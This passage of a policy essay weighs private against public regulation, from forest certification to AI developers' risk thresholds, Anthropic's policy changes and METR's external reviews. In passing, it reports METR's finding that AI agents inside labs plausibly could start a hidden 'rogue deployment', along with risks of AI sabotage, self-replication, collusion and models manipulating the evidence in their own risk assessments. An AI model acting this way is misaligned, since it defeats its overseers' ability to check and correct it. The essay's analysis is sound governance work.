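The total effect was small. Heilmayr and Lambin estimate that the schemes saved 3,820 hectares from conversion, while owners in the sample converted 124,000 hectares between 1986 and 2011. All three schemes had promised to end conversion. The study understates how well members kept this promise, because its second period includes years before the schemes took effect, but members clearly did not stop converting land at once.

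Chile still provides some of the best support for the independence premise in any of the three industries. Its native forest law spent 15 years in parliament before it passed in 2007. Meanwhile, companies had agreed to private limits under pressure from American customers and campaigners. The state played some part, since quasi-governmental agencies helped to create CERTFOR, and the companies knew that a law was pending and may have hoped to influence it. But CERTFOR achieved the least of the schemes, and pressure from foreign customers is a more plausible reason for the companies' agreement than a bill that had been stuck for years.

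#### Sweden

Sweden shows how certification works in a country with a strong state. Blackman and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Nordén and others, which used government inspection data and found that neither label reduced breaches of the rules protecting ecologically valuable areas. Swedish law already forbids owners to damage these areas when they fell trees, and a private rule that repeats a legal duty may add nothing if it is no better enforced than the law. All the large Swedish forest companies hold FSC certificates, so researchers can compare certified and uncertified owners only among the small private ones.

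#### Gabon and the Republic of Congo

The most encouraging recent evidence is about wildlife. Logging roads open remote forest to hunters, who mainly target large animals. FSC-certified companies in central Africa close old roads, forbid workers to carry wild meat or hunting gear, supply other meat and pay for patrols.

Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, paired seven certified logging concessions with seven uncertified ones nearby. They placed cameras at 474 points and collected nearly 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species. The cameras recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions. Forest elephants appeared 2.5 times as often and animals over 100 kilograms 2.7 times as often, but the rate did not differ for animals under 10 kilograms. One would expect this pattern if certification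 reduced hunting, and the researchers also found fewer signs of hunters in the certified forests.

The study has no photographs from before certification. Companies that already controlled hunting may have been more likely to seek a certificate, and pairing forests by location cannot rule this out. One certified company refused access. Camera counts depend on how much animals move as well as how many there are. But the difference was large, and it was consistent across all seven pairs for animals over 10 kilograms.

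This effect may be larger than the effects on tree cover because the company can close a road or search a lorry, but it cannot stop farmers outside its boundary from clearing land.

#### The wider evidence

Wolff and Schweinle reviewed 98 empirical studies published between 1993 and 2021, of which only 11 measured deforestation. Of the cases in those 11, 54 per cent showed a benefit and 46 per cent no effect. For damage to forests that remained standing, such as loss of species, 70 per cent of cases showed a benefit. Of the cases on financial outcomes, half showed gains for owners and a third showed losses, which helps to explain why many owners do not certify their forests.

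These counts probably overstate certification's benefits. They give careful and careless comparisons the same weight, and Blackman and colleagues note that studies which ignore self-selection usually reach more optimistic conclusions. Of the few studies they surveyed that tried to correct for it, one found that FSC certification reduced deforestation in Indonesian Borneo, though it left more small gaps in the forest. Studies in Peru and Cameroon found no reduction. Certification meets the effect premise in some places, more clearly for how companies log than for how much forest survives.

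### Whether the FSC replaced the state

Kern calls the FSC a "complete alternative to global governance through nation states". This is a fair description of how the institution works, since the FSC writes standards, sends auditors and withdraws certificates without any government vote. It could have continued to do so even if governments had abolished every international forest body in 2003.

But Kern also writes that the FSC "cannot replace national legislation". The FSC's first principle requires forest owners to obey the law, so a stricter forest law automatically raises the minimum for a certificate. Kern found the FSC more successful in industrial countries with long experience of managing forests than in developing countries where the state could not prevent illegal logging.

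Indonesia in the early 2000s was close to a case of private rules operating without a state. By one estimate, loggers felled 70 per cent of its timber illegally. In 2001 auditors withdrew the certificate of the country's largest certified teak plantation after serious breaches. By 2003 none of Indonesia's early FSC certificates remained, according to *From voluntary private to mandatory state governance in Indonesian forest certification* (Wibowo and Giessen, 2018).

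The withdrawals show that the auditors took the standard seriously, but losing a certificate penalizes only owners who need customers that care about certification. An owner who loses one can go on logging and sell the wood to buyers who do not ask about labels. By contrast, the American nuclear regulator stopped the danger from Peach Bottom's operators when it shut the plant.

The FSC has had more success in persuading governments to change rules. Russian law used to require companies that leased forest to cut all the timber in their plan, and officials could fine them for leaving trees. FSC auditors wanted some of those trees left for wildlife. In 2008 a logging company, the federal forest agency and the regional government of Karelia, next to Finland, signed an agreement that let certification proceed despite the conflict. Officials elsewhere in the north-west, which sells to Europe, also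 became more flexible. Regional officials and companies objected to the FSC's Russian standard in Khabarovsk, a Far Eastern region that sold more than 70 per cent of its timber exports to China.

The influence on Russia's statutes was less steady. The 1997 Forest Code included a vague requirement for certification, and the next version dropped it. The 2006 code made sustainable management one of its main aims, but the government did little to put this into practice. In 2013 the president told officials to encourage voluntary certification.

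The FSC's effect in Brazil is harder to judge, because the government was under foreign pressure over the Amazon before the FSC existed. Brazil had set up an environment ministry in 1992. A 2006 law on public forests required companies leasing them to have a sustainable management plan, and the rules for these leases later included independent certification. By 2015, though, the FSC had certified only about 1 per cent of Brazil's forest, and more of the certified area was in plantations than in the natural forest of the Amazon.

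In both countries the private standard seems to have helped officials and companies improve public rules, most clearly where exporters wanted access to European customers. This suggests that a private regime can add to state rules even where the state is weak. But the private regime did not replace state rules, because it worked partly by getting the state to do more.

Experience in other tropical countries is similar. Savilaakso and colleagues interviewed people involved in certification in Cameroon, Indonesia and Peru and concluded that it had improved logging practices and influenced policy, but that it can solve problems only within a single forest holding. *Voluntary Sustainability Certification and State Regulations* (Ningsih, Ingram and Savilaakso, 2020) examined a newer FSC standard for benefits such as clean water and stored carbon. In Indonesia the standard mostly supported state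 rules but sometimes contradicted them, and the state had not taken it over.

### Governments that made certification compulsory

Some governments have required certification, which the FSC could only encourage. Ontario made it mandatory for its major forest licensees, hoping to win recognition for its timber abroad. In Guatemala, the communities and companies that hold logging concessions in the Maya Biosphere Reserve must be certified. Gabon's 2018 order imposed the same requirement on its concession holders. Mexico's environment ministry instead promoted the FSC with economic and regulatory incentives, because it lacked the staff and money to enforce its own logging permits.

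Mexico's government has in effect informally delegated forest oversight to certifiers and could not easily take it back. Sweden's forest authorities can also rely on certifiers to monitor certified land, which lets them send their own inspectors elsewhere. But Sweden would still have those inspectors if the certifiers failed.

Indonesia built a state scheme that competes with the private ones. In 2003 its forestry ministry began to develop a system for checking that timber was legal and invited environmental groups to help. It issued the rules in 2009. The system, known by its Indonesian initials SVLK, uses much of the private schemes' method. Outside certification bodies audit forests and factories, and exporters need a document showing that their wood is legal. The ministry began to apply the system to all logging companies and exporters in 2013, but gave small firms more time.

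Wibowo and Giessen counted the companies that held certificates for handling timber:

| Year | FSC | LEI, an Indonesian private label | SVLK, the state scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 87 | 6 | None |
| 2012 | 175 | 6 | None |
| 2013 | 188 | 6 | 726 |
| 2014 | 193 | 5 | 894 |

The number of companies in the FSC scheme doubled in three years and then almost stopped growing. The state scheme had almost four times as many companies in its first full year. Both schemes operated in the same country at the same time and used similar auditors, which makes the difference in coverage between a voluntary rule and a compulsory one unusually easy to see.

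Indonesia reached far more firms with SVLK certification by requiring less of each. FSC certification covers wildlife, workers and local people, while an SVLK certificate for a factory mainly shows that its wood was legal. That can include timber from a forest the law allowed a company to clear.

Wibowo and Giessen interpret the scheme as an attempt by officials to reclaim authority from private bodies, many of them foreign. The ministry also had a commercial motive, because Indonesia was negotiating for easier access to the European Union's timber market. By then, the private schemes had shown for ten years that outside auditors could track timber through factories, so the Indonesian state could copy a method that already worked.

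### Import laws and what a certificate is worth

Countries that buy timber have also used the law. The United States extended the Lacey Act, a law against trade in illegal wildlife, to timber in 2008. The European Union began an action plan against illegal logging in 2003 and offered partnership agreements to countries that export timber. Under these agreements, the exporting country defines legal timber by its own laws, and independent auditors check that exports comply. Liu notes that the EU insisted on independent auditors because it had little confidence in public enforcement in those countries, so private inspectors checked wood that the exporting state had a duty to regulate.

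The EU Timber Regulation, which applied from 2013, banned illegal timber from the EU market and required companies that first placed timber there to exercise "due diligence", which meant finding out where the wood came from and judging the risk that it was illegal. Official licences under the partnership agreements counted as proof of legality. A private certificate could help a company make its case, but the regulation did not recognise any private label as enough.

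These laws gave importers, even those with no previous interest in forests, a legal reason to ask suppliers for evidence, and an FSC certificate was one way to provide it. Demand for certificates had come from campaigners and shoppers, but now it came partly from government regulation, so later growth in certification is weaker evidence that private rules can work independently.

In 2023 the EU adopted a stricter law, the Deforestation Regulation, to replace the Timber Regulation. It covers wood, cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soya, so it applies to farming that a timber label cannot cover. Goods must be legally produced and must not come from land deforested after the end of 2020. The EU has postponed the law's start twice, most recently in December 2025. Large and medium-sized companies must now comply from 30 December 2026 and the smallest from 30 June 2027.

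Under the new regulation, a company may use a certificate as information when it assesses the risk that its goods break the rules, but it must still do its own checks. An importer whose timber turns out to come from recently cleared land can face a penalty even if all of the timber carried the FSC label.

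## Whether private rules hold back public ones

Governments still have no forest convention 34 years after the Rio summit, and private certification has operated for nearly all of that time. Certification may have eased the pressure on governments to agree on one, or they may simply have gone on disagreeing. The argument for using AI companies' thresholds as a stopgap until governments agree on red lines holds only if any delay caused by private rules is short. Economists have modelled how firms forestall a law, and political scientists have run experiments on whether voluntary programmes weaken support for one, but nearly all of this work concerns rules within a single country.

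### How a voluntary cut forestalls a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; journal version 2000) presents a formal model of how firms try to avoid regulation by acting before the government does. It quotes the technical director of an American association of appliance makers, who said that the only way to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government". In the model, firms first decide how much to cut their pollution, if at all. Citizens see the cut and decide whether to organise for a law. Organising has a fixed cost, because people must learn how the pollution affects them, find others who care and agree on what to ask for. If citizens organise, they and the firms both spend money on lobbying, and a legal limit results. Firms then produce and sell under whatever limits they face.

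Citizens organise to demand a law only if its benefits would justify the money and effort needed to pass it. Firms can therefore prevent a campaign by voluntarily reducing harm just enough that the law's remaining benefits would no longer justify that money and effort.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would cut harm by 40 units, and that the effort of organising for it would be equivalent to 15 units of harm to citizens. If the firms do nothing, citizens organise and end up 25 better off. If the firms first cut harm by 25, a law would cut only another 15, which would merely offset the effort of organising, so nobody organises. Citizens are again 25 better off, but the firms have cut 25 units instead of 40 and spent nothing on lobbying.

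The same arithmetic gives the smallest sufficient cut for other costs of organising:

| Cost of organising | Smallest cut that forestalls the law | Public's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 35 |
| 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 or more | 0 | 0 |

The harm is the same in every row, so what the public gets depends entirely on how easily it can organise. Firms facing scattered or ill-informed opponents need to do very little. But if organising is very easy, forestalling the law may cost firms so much that they prefer to fight the law. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that government subsidies for consumer groups can backfire by replacing a cheap voluntary cut with a costly political contest.

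In the full model the public does slightly better than in the illustration. A voluntary cut makes citizens less eager to lobby and firms more determined to resist, so a later law would require a smaller additional cut. But that additional cut shrinks by less than the voluntary cut grows, so the total rises. If the firms had already cut 28 units, a law might add 15 and bring the total to 43. Citizens would then be indifferent between lobbying and not lobbying at 28 units instead of 25. Maxwell and colleagues prove that both firms and citizens gain from pre-emption, provided that neither side's lobbying much affects how well the other's works.

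They compare self-regulation with the law that citizens would actually have won. They also show that this law would usually be too weak, because citizens outnumber firms and so have a worse free-rider problem when they lobby.

To test the model, they looked at American releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which they describe as unregulated. Releases fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. They used membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, to gauge how likely each state was to regulate. For each additional member per thousand residents, releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower by about 5 per cent of the average. Conservationists also organise boycotts and complain to newspapers, so firms may have been responding to those pressures as well as to the threat of a law. The result also concerns only the first half of the model, that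 threatened firms cut more, and does not show that the cuts then kept any state from legislating.

### A promise that nobody can check

Maxwell and colleagues assume that firms cannot go back on a voluntary cut. A firm might build the cut into its equipment, or sell an environmental group the legal right to decide how the firm logs a forest. They also assume that citizens can see the cut before deciding whether to organise.

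Suppose instead that the firms promise 25 units and deliver 10, and nobody can tell. Citizens still believe a law would add only 15, so they do not organise and end up 10 better off. Had they known the true figure, they would have organised, because a law would add 30 at a cost of 15, leaving them 25 better off. People would therefore correct the shortfall if they could see it. Because it is hidden, they are 15 units worse off, and the firms save the expense of providing those units.

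Suspicion does not solve the problem, because citizens who assume that an industry promising an unverifiable cut of 25 will deliver only 10 will organise against honest industries too. An honest industry would then have no reason to make the cut, since it would pay for it and get the law anyway. Firms that intend to keep their word therefore have the most to gain from an outside auditor.

A promise can also weaken over time. Organising a campaign is probably cheapest just after an accident, when people are already paying attention. If a campaign costs 15 then and 30 five years later, an industry that first cut 25 to forestall a law can openly go back to cutting 10 and still face no campaign. A law passed in the first year would often have lasted longer, although the Environmental Protection Agency's repeated changes to its chemical accident rule show that public rules can weaken too.

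AI companies' risk thresholds are closer to the unverified case than to the model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that developers evaluate whether they meet their own standards and revise their commitments unilaterally. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly concludes that attestations, the evidence a company offers of how it runs its models, mean little without a trusted third party to verify them. The paper allows that an industry consortium could create such a verifier by accrediting laboratories or independent auditors.

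### Experiments on support for regulation

The second half of the model, that voluntary cuts weaken the demand for a law, is easier to test on people than on legislatures. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists (reached with help from the conservation group Audubon) and government officials. They told each group about voluntary programmes in which firms limited their own environmental damage, then measured how this affected support for stricter government rules. An earlier version covered six issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink, according to Dana and Nadler's *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019).

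Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The result is most striking for activists, who would bear much of the burden of organising and have the most practice at spotting token gestures. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined, so the full membership that makes a private rule more protective also makes it more likely to discourage a public one.

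In *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020) ran a survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,564 people in Switzerland while the country was considering a referendum on how Swiss firms should behave in other countries. About 60 per cent supported state intervention at the outset. Self-regulation reduced that support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially. This is reassuring if the public can judge credibility correctly, because empty promises would then do little to delay a law. But the respondents judged initiatives from descriptions in a survey, whereas real companies describe their own initiatives and may make weak ones sound credible.

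By contrast, in two other studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, Dana and Nadler found that a company's announcement could increase support for a law requiring the same practice. The effect depended on people's politics. In an American experiment on climate change, private action made conservatives and moderates less concerned about the problem and so less willing to support government action, but a separate effect that raised their support cancelled this out, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Private sector action may be linchpin to conservative support on climate change*.

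These results may be compatible, because the proposed laws differed. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring all firms to do what some already did, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further than the voluntary programmes. A private rule could make the first kind of law easier to pass by showing that the practice is feasible, and the second kind harder to pass by making the problem seem less urgent. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, company thresholds would make it easier to pass a law requiring every developer to have a threshold, but harder to agree on prohibitions.

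A later research team argued in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that voluntary action can change how people see a firm's credibility, the seriousness of the problem, and the need for regulation or its feasibility. Because these changes can offset one another, the team expected little overall effect in either direction and predicted that any influence would depend heavily on context. It designed two further randomised experiments to test this.

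All these experiments record what people say soon after reading a short description. A legislature hears from lobbyists for years, and a small fall in public support may make no difference to a bill that was going to pass or fail anyway. The experiments show that voluntary programmes can weaken demand for a stricter law, but they don't measure how many years a law is delayed, and the stopgap argument depends on that figure.

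### How private rules lead to public ones

A private rule reduces what a law would add, but it may also reduce the cost of getting one. Suppose organising for the 40-unit law costs 45, so nobody tries. An industry then adopts a code that cuts harm by 10 and produces agreed definitions, a way of testing compliance and trained auditors. These lower the cost of organising to 25. A law would now add 30, so citizens organise for it. The code has made a law more likely, which cannot happen in the model of Maxwell and colleagues, where a voluntary cut leaves the cost of organising unchanged.

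Governments have borrowed private standards. Indonesia's compulsory timber scheme used methods that private certifiers had tried first, and the NRC wrote the nuclear industry's own training method into a binding rule. The private programme that supplied this method was also the industry's main argument for delaying the rule.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes how a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked signatories to adopt a framework with essentially the same core elements as AI companies' own safety policies. The EU had required such a code before most companies published their policies, so the policies influenced the content of a public measure that was already planned.

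Private rules can also give some firms a reason to want a law. If a paint plant already spends $3 million a year to keep its solvent releases at 4 kilograms a day while an upstream competitor releases 10, a law setting the limit at 4 would cost the plant nothing extra and the competitor $3 million a year. Innes and Sam (2008) list this motive, known as raising rivals' costs, alongside the opposite motive of deterring campaigns for tighter standards. Maxwell and colleagues leave it out because their model assumes identical firms and no new entrants.

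Some firms do act on this motive. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of American health and safety standards, explains when companies seek stricter standards on their own products and shows how they get them by choosing what scientific information to give regulators. A firm with this motive will want a rule that its competitors find hard to meet, which may not be the rule that best protects the public. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI may have had a similar interest when they asked the UN Security Council for common safeguards.

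The evidence that private rules produce useful data is weaker. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations keeps its grades confidential, and the chemical association would not tell researchers which firms had been members in some years. The best example of data changing behaviour comes from disclosure required by law. When the government published the first Toxic Release Inventory in June 1989, firms that had reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Those with the largest falls later cut their emissions more than their peers did. Maxwell and colleagues argue that the inventory made it easier to organise for regulation, and that this threat led firms to cut more. By their account, Montana, which a copper company had once dominated, was the only state where releases per dollar of output did not fall.

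An industry's private rules can prepare the way for laws or hold them back, depending partly on how the industry uses them. The American Chemistry Council cited its Responsible Care program when it welcomed a proposal to weaken federal accident rules, but forest certifiers pressed Russian officials to change rules that hindered better logging.

### Negotiations between states

None of these studies measured whether a company's rule delayed a treaty. Historically, private rules have often followed failed negotiations. The Carnegie Endowment (1998) described voluntary codes for multinational companies emerging in place of international law after talks on corporations' rights and duties had failed or achieved little. More recently, public bodies and companies have created more than 400 joint governance initiatives in twenty years, while growth in traditional intergovernmental organisations has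 slowed (Thrall, 2021). This could mean that private rules crowd out treaties or that they fill the space treaties leave.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a case in which governments turn to weak voluntary agreements because political opposition has already made an environmental tax impossible. Removing the agreement would then not make the tax more likely. Similarly, the US government might well have rejected new global structures for AI even if no company had written a risk threshold.

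The World Association of Nuclear Operators and the Forest Stewardship Council are the private regimes that most resemble a substitute for a treaty. Governments later adopted a treaty on nuclear safety but still have none on forests. Their earlier attitudes explain this difference better than the private regimes do. Governments with reactors already had regulators and had just seen Chernobyl, while the forest countries had just refused to accept binding rules. However, the nuclear treaty is weak, perhaps because the operators' association made a stronger one seem unnecessary.

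Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, extended the earlier work to a contest over time between a firm, activists and a regulator. They found that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. If there is a regulator, the firm regulates itself to pre-empt public rules. Otherwise, it does so to prevent or end a boycott. The model suggests that AI developers have more reason to forestall laws at home than a treaty abroad, because no world regulator threatens them. But a treaty on red lines would rely on national regulators for enforcement, and a country that has put off creating a regulator would find it harder to join.

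Organising is also much harder between states than within one, since a single major power can refuse to take part. A treaty on red lines is near the bottom row of the table above, where firms can forestall public rules with a small concession or none. Thresholds are therefore unlikely to be the main reason there is no treaty. They could matter more after a serious AI accident, when agreement would briefly be easier and governments reluctant to act could point to the companies' promises.

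Public opinion is unlikely to push such governments very hard. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical AI rules that varied in their aims, who ran them and whether they were national or international. On average, people preferred government rules to company rules and international rules to national ones, but each preference shifted choices by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 12 for the preference for safety over innovation. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The study did not test whether private rules hold back public ones, but it suggests that support for a treaty is weakest in China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement matters most.

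The size of the delay is therefore unknown, though it is probably small while the great powers are unwilling to negotiate. Verification affects how much delay is tolerable. In the earlier calculation, thresholds that cut the yearly risk by 20 per cent were worth having if they delayed agreement by less than two years. If companies deliver only two-fifths of what they promise, as in the example of 10 units out of 25, thresholds cut the risk by 8 per cent and the tolerable delay falls to eight months. The actual delay would not shrink, because governments that believed the promise would be as slow to act as if the companies had kept it.

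## Who writes, checks and changes the AI thresholds

The protection that thresholds give while states negotiate depends on what they require a company to do and whether the company does it. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of its most serious thresholds, and its policy did not require it to stop. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to write and follow such policies, but mostly let each company set its own limits.

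### What four developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version of 8 July) covers four dangers: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems that could secretly sabotage important work, and AI that can automate research. For each, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and what the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. The industry measures are much stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

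OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it could make known routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" capability if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the April 2025 framework the foundation of its approach.

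Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, identifies the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The 17 April version raised one of the security standards and added a section on governance. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged that version an improvement but found the governance section thin and the framework still reliant on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

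The Chinese example comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute that wrote its framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory tested models for seven kinds of risk, including self-replication and collusion between AI systems. It calls an intolerable threshold a "red line" and an early warning a "yellow line". These red lines are one laboratory's thresholds and involve no agreement between states. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment in February under the same title. The framework does not bind the companies behind China's most widely used models, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

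| Developer | Trigger | What must follow | Who decides | What outsiders see | Who changes the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One of four capabilities | Planned safeguards and a risk report; a delay only in some competitive situations | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Redacted risk reports every three to six months, some with an outside review | The board, after consulting a trust |
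| OpenAI | High or Critical capability in one of three areas | Safeguards before release, or during development | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group | Findings published with each major model | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level | Security and release safeguards | Google | What Google publishes about its models | Google |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A yellow or red line in one of seven areas | Stronger safeguards after a yellow line, suspension after a red one | The laboratory | Published test results | The laboratory |

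The trust in Anthropic's row is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a member of staff. None of the four organisations gives outsiders a vote on whether a model has crossed a threshold or may go ahead.

Outsiders have recently gained better access, though. In the first half of 2026, METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. METR could publish that conclusion but could not order any company to act on it.

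### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, defining levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

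Anthropic removed that unconditional commitment in the rewrite of 24 February 2026. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose influence and the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

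The argument is sound within limits, and any firm in a competitive industry could make it. A firm that makes it also concedes that a threshold set by one company cannot work as a general limit. Anthropic writes that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments.

Anthropic still promises to delay models in some circumstances, but only models it calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

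| Situation, as Anthropic judges it | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It is in the lead, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one has weak safeguards | No duty to delay |

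The last row follows from the other two and describes the situation where a rule would be most useful. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, and it is free to do so. But the Seoul promise to stop made no exception for careless competitors, and Anthropic's current policy contains no such promise.

OpenAI and Google had already made similar reservations. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that the overall risk will not rise much. Google wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

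In other ways the rewrite made Anthropic more open, and Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to increase transparency and accountability. The company must now publish a risk report every three to six months that covers its released models and its riskiest internal ones, and must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must approve the report. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

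#### Smaller revisions

Anthropic lists its changes publicly, so readers can see whether each one made its policy stricter or looser. The change most relevant to red lines came in October 2024 and concerned self-replication, which campaigners want states to ban outright when it is unauthorised. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help, and crossing it would have triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint" that leads only to more tests and faster preparation, because it no longer thought the abilities it had specified called for the stricter safeguards.

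On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The reasoning may have been right, but a requirement constrains a company much less if the company can change it just before it takes effect.

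Other changes were stricter. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In April 2026 it let the trust demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewer. Since a July update, it has had to disclose each redaction in a public report. But the same update reduced access inside the company. The full report must now go to only 200 employees, rather than all staff with ordinary clearance.

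Anthropic has also admitted breaking its own rules. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of its tests, and not designed the tests in one area to provide the safety margin that its policy described. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Its remedies included doubling the interval between tests from three months to six and removing the fixed margin. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing such small breaches, but some of the remedies changed the rules to match what it was already doing.

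OpenAI's revisions have also been mixed. In April 2025 it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI said at the time that the same revision introduced reports on how well its safeguards work, which an internal advisory group reviews before advising OpenAI's leaders whether a model is safe enough to release.

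### Anthropic's AI research threshold, step by step

The clearest test of a company threshold so far concerns AI that can do AI research. Anthropic treats this capability as especially dangerous because models that improve their successors could quickly lead to the other dangers its policy covers.

A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons probably connected with automated research. Anthropic counts progress as dramatically faster if it observes or expects double the normal rate and automation could plausibly account for much of the increase.

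The policy illustrates doubling with a normal year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth, so 81-fold growth in a single year would count as double the rate. A year of 27-fold growth would not count, because it is three times the normal growth but only one and a half times the normal rate.

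In July 2026 Anthropic specified that its threshold compares the rate of AI progress with the earlier rate, not with the rate that would have occurred without AI's help. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut yearly growth from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the threshold would not be crossed because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady overall rate suggests that this has not begun. But the definition also means that a company's research can depend on AI for some time before any extra duty applies.

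#### From "not yet" to "met"

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of that month's risk report and did not think the evidence adequately supported the company's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting reliable answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

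Anthropic's next report, the *Risk Report* published in August 2026, assesses the risk of sabotage through a long chain of claims. Claude, the company's own model, reviews that assessment in one section. Anthropic warns in its policy that at this threshold AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. A model's review may find mistakes, but it is not an independent check on whether the model is trustworthy.

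METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speedup.

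Five days later Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing, ahead of its stock market flotation, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy requires Anthropic to act if it expects a doubling, even if it has not yet seen one, so the threshold is more cautious than one that requires proof.

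METR's evidence does not settle whether Anthropic should have acted sooner. Well-specified tasks are only part of what Anthropic means by overall capability, and METR reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so reasonable people could have disagreed in August. But under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement, and no outside body can overrule them.

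#### What outsiders could check

Anthropic could redact anything in METR's assessment that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions protected "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

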